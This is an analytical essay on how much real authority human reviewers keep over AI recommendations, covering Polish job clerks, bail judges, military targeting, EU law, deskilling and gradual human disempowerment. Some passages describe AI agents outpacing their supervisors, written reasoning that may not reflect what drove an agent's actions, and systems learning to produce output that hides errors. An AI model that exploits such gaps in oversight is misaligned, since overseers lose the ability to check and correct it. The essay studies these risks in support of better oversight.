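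Ben may turn out to be happy with the move. He may have had good reason to trust the chatbot about salaries, but he had no reason to trust it about how much he would miss singing, which it had no information about. He could have asked it for a list of things to consider instead of a decision. That would have left the choice to him, although the chatbot would still have determined what went on the list.

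## How much say remains for people who approve machine recommendations

Ben could have ignored the chatbot without explaining himself to anyone. Clerks, judges and doctors who review a machine's recommendations also formally have the final say, but they decide for other people, often in a hurry and sometimes with a supervisor watching. Companies and governments promise to keep a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve a machine's proposal before it takes effect. How much say that person has depends on their working conditions.

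### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a bank requires a loan officer's approval for every recommendation its scoring system makes. To have real authority, the officer needs time to examine each file, information that doesn't come from the system, the skill to judge it, permission to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. If recommendations come faster and in greater numbers, she can lose all of these even though the bank's rules stay the same.

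A reviewer who handles 40 applications in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, enough time to call an applicant's employer. If software prepares 400 applications a day for her to approve, she has 72 seconds for each and can do little more than read the system's summary. If the system has recorded the wrong income, the summary will contain the same mistake, so reading it won't help her find it.

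AI agents make independent checking harder still. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a supervisor would have to follow an agent's plans, tool use and written reasoning, which appear faster than anyone can review them. The written reasoning also may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes the tests.

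Skill fades without practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases when someone has to step in. A loan officer who approves 400 recommendations a day, for example, may seldom practice assessing an applicant from scratch.

The bank can also tacitly withdraw an officer's permission to refuse a recommendation. If it has hired only enough staff to spend 72 seconds on each file, an officer who spends 12 minutes on the doubtful ones will leave others unfinished, and her manager will probably ask her to speed up. She also has a reason to accept the recommendation if she alone must answer for the result of refusing it, because if she accepts she can point to the score.

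Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found evidence of this effect among American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with judges feeling less liable for a mistake when the algorithm had recommended the same decision. If so, a recommendation can change a decision even if it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

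### Polish clerks who rarely refused

Poland's job centres gave their clerks few of these conditions. In 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles of assistance, using a simple points system rather than machine learning. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how it worked. The software took the answers to eight questions from existing records, and a clerk entered the answers to 16 more after an interview. It then added up the points and recommended a profile. About a third of unemployed people went into the third profile, which excluded them from most employment programmes, and they could not appeal.

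A clerk could change the profile, but had to type a justification and saw an on-screen reminder that the system recorded all changes. Accepting the recommendation required no explanation. Clerks nearly always accepted it. Ministry data published in 2015 show that they changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts corrections at below 4 per cent, so the widely quoted figure of under 1 per cent seems to describe only the system's early period.

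*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that Polish employment clerks were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each clerk responsible for helping them into work, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

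Almost half the clerks, 49.3 per cent, had changed a profile at least once. This is consistent with a low rate of changes, since a clerk with 234 people who changed 0.58 per cent of their profiles would change only one or two. Many clerks evidently knew how to refuse and were occasionally willing to, but so few refusals could have had little effect on who received help.

The clerks had more influence over the answers they entered. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. Some clerks ticked whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition". Others decided that a homeless person belonged in the third profile and made sure they got it, whatever the automatic score. Clerks also sometimes chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted, to avoid having to justify a correction.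 The rate of corrections therefore understates the clerks' influence on the outcome, though people whose clerk simply read out the questions benefited little from it.

The labour ministry held much of the power that the clerks lacked. The software settled individual cases, but ministry officials decided in advance roughly how many people would end up in each group. Internal documents obtained by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur show that officials tuned the formula to put 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. Officials later changed the targets to 70 per cent and 15 per cent, which they expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people. Neither parliament nor the public knew about these targets.

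Thousands of separate refusals by clerks had not ended the arrangement, but a court ruling did. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on which personal data the system used had to be set by an act of parliament, and the government abandoned profiling in 2019.

### American judges who often refused

American judges have been much more willing to disagree with an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm estimates this risk and recommends release or detention, but the judge decides. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain,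 according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Angelova and colleagues tested whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. Lenient judges see more misconduct than strict ones simply because they release more defendants, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80 per cent whom the algorithm rated safest. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

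The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances. Less accurate judges could see the same information but gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became stricter after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a violent crime while on release. All the judges could change the outcome, but only a few used that power to make more accurate decisions.

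*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges chose between releasing a defendant on a signed promise to return and demanding cash bail. They received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases, chosen at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Their decisions were as accurate with a recommendation as without one. The algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judges, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

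The comparison with the other cases is better evidence of the algorithm's power than the 70 per cent figure, and it suggests the recommendations made little difference. *Man and machine* finds no sign that judges rely too much on algorithms, and cites research on sentencing in Virginia in which the effect of the recommendations shrank over time. However, nearly all the good studies come from the United States and cover only a few tools.

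Several differences probably help explain why judges refused recommendations so much more often than Polish clerks. The judges were used to making up their own minds and had information that the algorithm lacked. The clerks had about five minutes to gather any information and had to justify each refusal to a ministry that could see it. Because the two groups also did different jobs in different countries, the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. It does show that automation bias is too simple an explanation, since people with a formal right to refuse use it at very different rates.

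Research on doctors also suggests that outcomes depend on what the reviewer knows. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions improved radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. They also cite research on written guidelines, which doctors can likewise follow or override. Most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

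A better machine may also make its reviewer less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who assessed candidates with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters accounted for this effect. Dell'Acqua concludes that an employer may sometimes get the best results from people and AI together by using a less accurate system. Few employers would buy one, and the finding might not hold for a system so accurate that people can rarely improve on it.

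### Approving military targets

An officer who approves an attack has to judge whether the target is a lawful military one, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and whether the information is current. Software can help identify a target and estimate how many people are nearby, but the officer still has to decide how many civilian deaths a particular gain would justify.

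Much military AI is meant to speed up such decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American command strategy with three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second, to analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide sooner. Defence companies also sell software that proposes kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. According to The Straits Times, AI can shorten these from hours to minutes or seconds and greatly increase the number of potential targets.

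Armed forces are likely to use the time saved by faster analysis to attack sooner or to attack more targets, because speed lets them strike before an enemy moves or fires. They could instead use it for human judgement. If software does three hours' work in five minutes and the target is a bridge, the officer could spend the rest of the time checking. But longer target lists leave less time for each target. An officer with three hours to review a list has half an hour per target if there are 6, but only one minute if there are 180. A minute may be enough to confirm that the coordinates match the building in the photograph, but not to find out whether a family has moved in.

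Rejecting a recommended target can also be dangerous in war, because the target may escape and attack the officer's own side. Some defensive weapons have to respond to incoming missiles within seconds, so nobody could usefully review each shot. People control these weapons mainly by deciding in advance where and when to switch them on and what they may fire at. This can give commanders real authority if the situation stays close to what they expected.

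In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. That month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. A written agreement would mean little unless it defined involvement, because an officer who has one minute to review each of 180 targets is still involved in every strike.

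### What European law requires

European law defines more fully what a human reviewer must be able to do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

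Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to click "approve". A person who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count, and a genuine reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling closed a related gap by counting the score itself as a decision. By similar reasoning, a court might have treated a Polish profile as an automated decision even though clerks had the right to change it, because they seldom did.

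Because this test depends on what reviewers do in practice, it is hard to evade but also hard to apply. A low override rate is ambiguous, so a court would need evidence of how the lender's staff reached their decisions, and the applicant is unlikely to have any.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. By Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard or reverse them. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to ensure that their overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

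These duties cover skill and permission to refuse more clearly than time. Neither article limits caseloads or protects an employee who misses a target because she took time to check carefully. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. A regulator could interpret the duty to provide support as including a limit on workload, but employers can't yet know whether one will.

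They also do not have to comply yet. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Blame without control

A reviewer who lacks real authority may still take the blame. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the human operator can end up bearing "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities".

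The loan officer with 72 seconds per file is in this position. If the scoring system wrongly rejects a hundred applicants, the bank has a hundred records with her name on them. Disciplining her would not reduce the caseload, and her replacement would make the same mistakes. The records do not name the people who chose the caseload and bought the system, though those people had more power to prevent the errors.

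Albright's judges seem to show the opposite, since a recommendation apparently protected them from blame. Both effects can discourage refusal. A reviewer who approves a bad recommendation may share the blame with the system or take all of it, but one who rejects a good recommendation almost certainly takes all of it. An employer can remove this imbalance only by holding managers responsible for the caseload and not punishing honest refusals that turn out badly.

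Reviewers sometimes deserve blame, as when someone has twelve minutes and the right documents but spends the time on the phone to a friend. It is reasonable to judge how much blame a reviewer deserves by whether they had the conditions for real authority.

### Stating reasons before approving

Mitchell and colleagues propose requiring reviewers to think for themselves before they can approve a recommendation. In one version, called pre-commitment, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the machine's recommendation. A bail judge, for example, would write "release" or "detain" and only then see the risk score. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record of the judge's own view. In another version, the system interrupts at high-stakes moments and prompts the reviewer to state what assumption an approval rests on, or what evidence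 would change their mind.

Poland required written reasons only from clerks who disagreed with the software, which made agreeing easier. Mitchell and colleagues' questions would make approval take effort as well. An employer that asked staff for a short reason whether they agreed or disagreed would at least stop favouring agreement with the machine.

The obvious cost is time. If each answer takes a minute, an officer with 400 files would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes of her day writing reasons. Asking only about the 40 largest loans would take 40 minutes. There is also a risk that she overturns recommendations that were right. Let q be the share of recommendations that are wrong, g the extra share of these that the question helps her catch, and w the share of correct recommendations that it leads her to reject by mistake. If every wrong decision costs L and her time costs c per file, the question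 is worth asking when

[qg − (1 − q)w]L > c.

Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the question helps her catch a fifth of them, and a wrong decision costs £1,000. If she makes no new mistakes, the benefit is £10 per file, far more than the 50p a minute of her time might cost. But if the question also leads her to reject 1 per cent of the correct recommendations, the benefit falls to 50p and the bank gains nothing. The record of the bail judges makes this a serious worry. The proposal needs to make reviewers better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, as pay and feedback did for Shaw and Nave's participants, and not just more willing to disagree.

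More careful approvals would also give AI systems better examples to learn from, a benefit the formula leaves out. Companies train many of these systems on people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers accept whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the systems may learn to produce more of it, which would make errors harder to spot. This prediction is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured the effect.

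Their wider claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using AI weakens the attention and skill needed to supervise it. Their evidence includes self-reports from programmers and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as it works. The Virginia research partly supports the objection, since judges there came to rely less on recommendations. But a judge who sees one score per defendant has a much easier task than someone supervising an agent through a hundred steps.

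Stating reasons can also become routine. A reviewer may paste the same sentence into every file or ask another AI system to write the reasons. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend combining the questions with other measures, including breaks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that the reviewer must not benefit from approving the output. According to The Straits Times, airlines already train pilots in how automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand from time to time.

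Employers control most of these measures. The loan officer can't reduce her own caseload, and if her bank adds a question that takes a minute to answer for each file but still expects 400 files a day, she will have 12 seconds left to read each one.

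## Why delegation may spread and become hard to reverse

The loan officer's managers set her caseload, but they may feel they have little choice, because a bank that checks loans slowly can lose customers to faster banks. Pressures like this are central to Kulveit and colleagues' theory of gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

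The argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, which gives people influence that nobody had to grant them. A company that needs skilled staff has to pay them, and a government that relies on income tax benefits when its taxpayers prosper. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

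But being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved, and used force to make them work. People gain influence from being needed only if they can withhold what others want from them, as workers can when they are free to strike or leave. Institutions also serve people they don't need. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people won the vote when rulers needed them as workers and soldiers, but this doesn't settle how long votes would remain effective once rulers no longer needed them.

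The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* adds that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people now, which Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less to lose to AI.

If AI did people's work better or more cheaply, they would no longer be needed for it. Earlier machines replaced workers in particular jobs, and many of those workers found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people in nearly every kind of thinking, including whatever the new jobs require. This is a forecast, and people still contribute a good deal. Users make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code, and OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its models. But people could lose their leverage even if AI didn't replace all of them, just as a union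 whose members do a tenth of an industry's work can't shut it down by striking.

Some managers and officials would prefer to keep people in charge even at a cost. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitors who don't bear this cost will displace them, as happened to the fifty bank managers who wanted to keep human underwriters. How much of the economy they lose depends on whether the cost is one-off or permanent. Suppose human-run and AI-run firms each start with half of an economy's resources. If the human-run firms give up a tenth of their resources at the start and then grow as fast as the AI-run firms, their share falls to 47 per cent and stays there. If they instead keep all their resources at the start but grow by 4 per cent a year while the AI-run firms grow by 5 per cent, their share falls to 38 per cent after 50 years and 13 per cent after 200.

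The competitive pressure to delegate is also weaker in some fields than in others. Courts do not compete with cheaper courts for cases, and a law requiring every bank to employ underwriters would stop any bank from gaining an advantage by dismissing them. A legislature cannot impose such a law on rival states, so the pressure is probably strongest in armed forces and in industries that governments consider vital.

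Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence over the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. If wages shrink, workers have less money to spend on products or political campaigns, while companies that profit from AI have more to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A government that taxes those companies instead of its citizens' wages has less reason to listen to voters. If AI also produces much of what people read and watch, people may find it harder to organise. Voters may therefore have lost much of their influence over the state by the time they try to use it to protect their place in the economy.

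Mutual reinforcement need not end in a total loss. Suppose each loss of influence causes a further loss k times as large. If k is less than 1, an initial loss L grows to

L(1 + k + k² + …) = L / (1 − k).

With k at 0.5, an initial loss of 10 per cent ends at 20 per cent. People lose all influence only if k stays at 1 or above. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate k, and some effects work in the opposite direction. For example, people who lose their jobs still have votes and may use them to restrict AI.

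### States that can do without their citizens' work

Some governments have needed little from their citizens, and their history provides a rough test of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources. They contrast these with South Korea and Taiwan, which had few resources to sell and relied on educated workers. Both countries industrialised under dictatorships and moved to democracy from the late 1980s.

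Equatorial Guinea fits the pattern. President Teodoro Obiang took power in 1979, and companies found large oil fields off the coast in the 1990s. The oil greatly raised GDP per person, but much of the population stayed poor and Obiang remained in office.

Kuwait has treated its citizens far better. Its oil pays for free health care and schooling, the state employs most citizens who work, and nobody pays income tax. Yet in May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis lost their main formal check on the government while keeping these benefits, which resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

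Norway is the usual counterexample. It found oil in 1969, remained a democracy and saved much of the money in a public fund. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still depends on people who work and pay tax. Its example shows that a state can resist the temptations of oil money, but not that a state would serve citizens whose work it no longer needed.

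These cases are too few and too different to prove much. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American support, and North Korea has always needed its people's labour without giving them any say. The comparison might even understate the danger, because AI, unlike oil, might replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order.

### Would loyal AI systems warn people?

In the online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people would see the danger coming if their AI systems were loyal to them. A shareholder or minister could ask an AI system whether a proposed arrangement would leave them without power, get an honest answer and choose a different one. They would do this out of self-interest, without a grand agreement to save humanity. They could even let AI run their companies, as long as they still decided how to spend the profits. Duvenaud,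 who co-wrote the paper, accepted that the objection was obvious and that the paper had not directly addressed it.

A few months later, Jan Kulveit gave a fuller answer in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). Kulveit agrees that a personal AI representative would help a little, but companies and states would have representatives too, and could afford more powerful ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but a human can sometimes outwit them because they are human too. A cheap AI system would probably lose to the best one the company could buy.

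Kulveit also thinks AI would help companies more than individuals, even if everyone used equally good systems. A company now spreads its thinking across many people, who misunderstand one another and lose information. It could design its AI systems to share everything and work towards the same goals. Citizens' AI representatives would each serve a different person and have to bargain among themselves. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state that aims to empower its citizens. He admits there is no good theory of how differences in intelligence affect bargaining, and his research group had to cut back its experiments on the question for lack of money.

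This answer is more convincing about ordinary citizens than about owners. One reader of Kulveit's post asked why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders. If AI systems follow instructions, shareholders and directors seem well placed to keep control, which would leave power with a small group of people rather than with nobody. Another reader suggested a government-run parliament in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative. That would remove the inequality between representatives, but citizens would depend on the government running the parliament.

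A warning is also useful only to people who can act on it. An honest AI system could warn each of the fifty bank managers, but no manager acting alone could save human underwriting. The objection would be stronger if AI representatives could also help the managers reach and enforce an agreement. Some of Kulveit's readers expect AI representatives to do this better than human negotiators, but nobody has shown that they would.

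### Taking a decision back

Suppose a bank has let software approve its loans for ten years and now wants people to decide again. Its managers could withdraw the software's permission in an afternoon. But to replace it, they would need underwriters who can judge an application, time to train them, and directors who trust their judgement over the software's.

All of these become harder to find over time. Experienced underwriters retire, and junior staff who never practised on simple loans can't take over the difficult ones. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a model by Enrique Ide in which companies automate entry-level work and beginners no longer pick up unwritten knowledge from experts. This can slow long-run growth, even though each company had good reasons to automate.

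The best-known evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations without AI, from the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after.

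Before they had used AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among 648 patients. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

The study compared two periods without randomising, so something other than AI may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection fell more at centres that started with higher rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors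 can be influenced. But chance could produce the same pattern, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the AI was off, which would be easier to fix.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

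| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. However, the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so a moderate loss of skill is still possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

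The two studies measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and may have come to rely on it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether, so they may have returned to their old habits.

AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors who trained without it, though the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on lost skills in just one study, the Polish one. The medical evidence therefore justifies concern, but not a confident claim that using AI makes doctors worse.

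If the Polish result is right, it gives hospitals a reason to delegate more. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a hospital gains 8.1 points when AI is on and loses 6 points when it is off. It will find adenomas in more patients than it did before it had AI if it uses AI in more than

6 / (6 + 8.1) ≈ 43 per cent

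of examinations, and it will do best if it never switches the system off. Its doctors would then get no practice without AI, and nobody would find out how well they could manage alone.

### Is there a threshold at 0.85?

Small losses of skill might add up to a sudden collapse. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) places this collapse at the point where AI reaches about 85 per cent of human capability. The paper measures capability as K, an AI system's score on a test divided by a human expert's score, with a maximum of 1. If the threshold is real, AI had crossed it by March 2023, when GPT-4's average K was 0.86 across tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 was 0.96.

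The model has two equations. H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. The small number ε allows someone with almost no skill to start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects. As people lose skill, the gap between AI's ability K and their own skill H widens, so they delegate more and lose skill faster.

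Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. When K was below 0.80, average human capability settled above 0.80. It settled at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. Capability fell most steeply at a K of 0.85, though changing the model's assumptions moved this point to between 0.82 and 0.92.

To set the forgetting rate β, Park and colleagues used reported declines in four fields and the formula

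β = −ln(1 − decline) / time.

In relative terms, detection fell by 21 per cent in the Polish study, which over 12 weeks gives a β of 0.02 per week. Since this formula can fit any single decline exactly, the fit does not test the model. Some of the declines are doubtful too. In one experiment, students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it than students who had never used it, which suggests that they learned less rather than forgot what they knew. In another study, 38 per cent of airline pilots failed a simulator task, which Park and colleagues treat as a 38 per cent loss of ability.

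They then fitted the learning equation to the mathematics scores of 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. With three adjustable numbers, the equation accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores. The fit is not evidence for a threshold at 0.85, because K does not appear in the learning equation. Many other things also changed as the internet spread.

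The threshold comes from the simulations, in which random events push individuals into dependence before K reaches 1. Under the equations alone, a society that delegates nothing and keeps all its skills is stable whenever K is below 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data support their rates of skill loss but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model.

They also estimate that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The estimate depends heavily on ε, which they set at 0.01, so that people with almost no skill learn extremely slowly. But every child starts without skill in mathematics or medicine and can become competent in years, because teachers and books already exist. Recovery would take centuries only if the society had also lost its teachers and books.

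Practice helps in the simulations. When K was 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but 0.31 is still less than a third of the maximum. The student experiment is better evidence that losses are avoidable, because students whose AI gave hints instead of answers did not fall behind.

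### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues ask what happens to the knowledge in those books. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's condition. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns how to treat her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She decides how much to study based only on what it does for her patient, because she gains nothing from adding to other doctors' knowledge. If an AI agent tells her what is wrong with the patient, she studies less, and other doctors lose what she would have added.

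Something similar may already be happening online. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the website Stack Overflow now that they can ask AI. People also read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of what a person knows about their own case. In slightly simplified notation,

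Y = y₀ + λe + A,

where y₀ is what the person knows without trying, e is their effort, λ is how much effort teaches them, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. G(X) and G(Y) are the chances of getting the general and specific parts of the problem right. The person chooses effort so that

e = [cG(X)g(Y)]<sup>s</sup>,

where c is a constant and g(Y) is how much a little more precision would improve the chance of getting the specific part right. The bracket is the reward for a little more effort. The exponent s is the elasticity of effort, so if the reward falls by 1 per cent, effort falls by about s per cent. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because specific facts are useless to someone who can't interpret them. Accurate advice makes effort less worthwhile, because the person already knows most of what it would reveal.

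The next generation inherits general knowledge with precision

X<sub>next</sub> = 1 / [v + 1/(X + μNe)].

Here N is the number of people who pool what they learn, μ is how much each person's effort adds to the pool, and v is how quickly old knowledge goes out of date. Suppose X is 4 and v is 0.1. If people's efforts add 4, the next generation inherits general knowledge of 1/(0.1 + 1/8), or about 4.4. If better AI leads people to add only 1, the next generation inherits 1/(0.1 + 1/5), or about 3.3. Effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge, so that generation may contribute even less.

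Whether this decline stops depends on s. If s is below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate. If s is above 4, there can be a threshold level of general knowledge. A society that starts above it keeps a large stock of knowledge, while one that starts below it gradually loses its knowledge. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy general knowledge falls to zero in every society, however much it had at the start. People would then have excellent advice about their own circumstances but understand too little to use it.

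Moderately accurate AI can therefore be better than highly accurate AI in the long run. More accuracy always helps people in the short run, but the benefit shrinks as the advice approaches perfection, while the damage from losing general knowledge grows. Under a mild assumption about what people know without AI, there is one best level of accuracy, above which welfare falls. (In some cases the best level is zero.) When very many people share knowledge, the ratio of this level to the level at which collapse becomes inevitable approaches

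s / (s + 1).

If s is above 4, the best level of accuracy is more than 80 per cent of the collapse level. A regulator who aimed for the best level would have little room for error, since raising accuracy by less than 25 per cent could lead to collapse.

The model is purely theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate s. An elasticity above 4 seems high, because economists usually find that the hours people work respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, although people may give up studying more readily than paid work. Professional rules also make collapse less likely by limiting how far effort can fall. For example, a medical school can require years of training however good the AI is.

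The basic model also assumes that only people produce general knowledge, but AI can already make discoveries in fields where a computer can check the results, such as mathematics. When Acemoglu and colleagues add AI-produced knowledge to the model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate AI advice still reduces it. This added knowledge would do more to protect the quality of decisions than to protect people's ability to resume making them. A hospital might have access to excellent medical knowledge that none of its doctors understood well enough to use without the AI.

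Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make AI advice less accurate by adding random errors. If a society had lost too much knowledge, the regulator would first suppress the advice entirely, so that people had to learn again, and later allow it up to the optimal level of accuracy. This policy would be hard to defend to a patient who received worse treatment so that future doctors would know more, and hard to maintain if hospitals in other countries could offer advice without the added errors.

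Improving how people share knowledge has neither drawback. In the model, increasing N always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. For example, a government could pay doctors and programmers to publish what they learn from difficult cases, which they otherwise have no reason to do.

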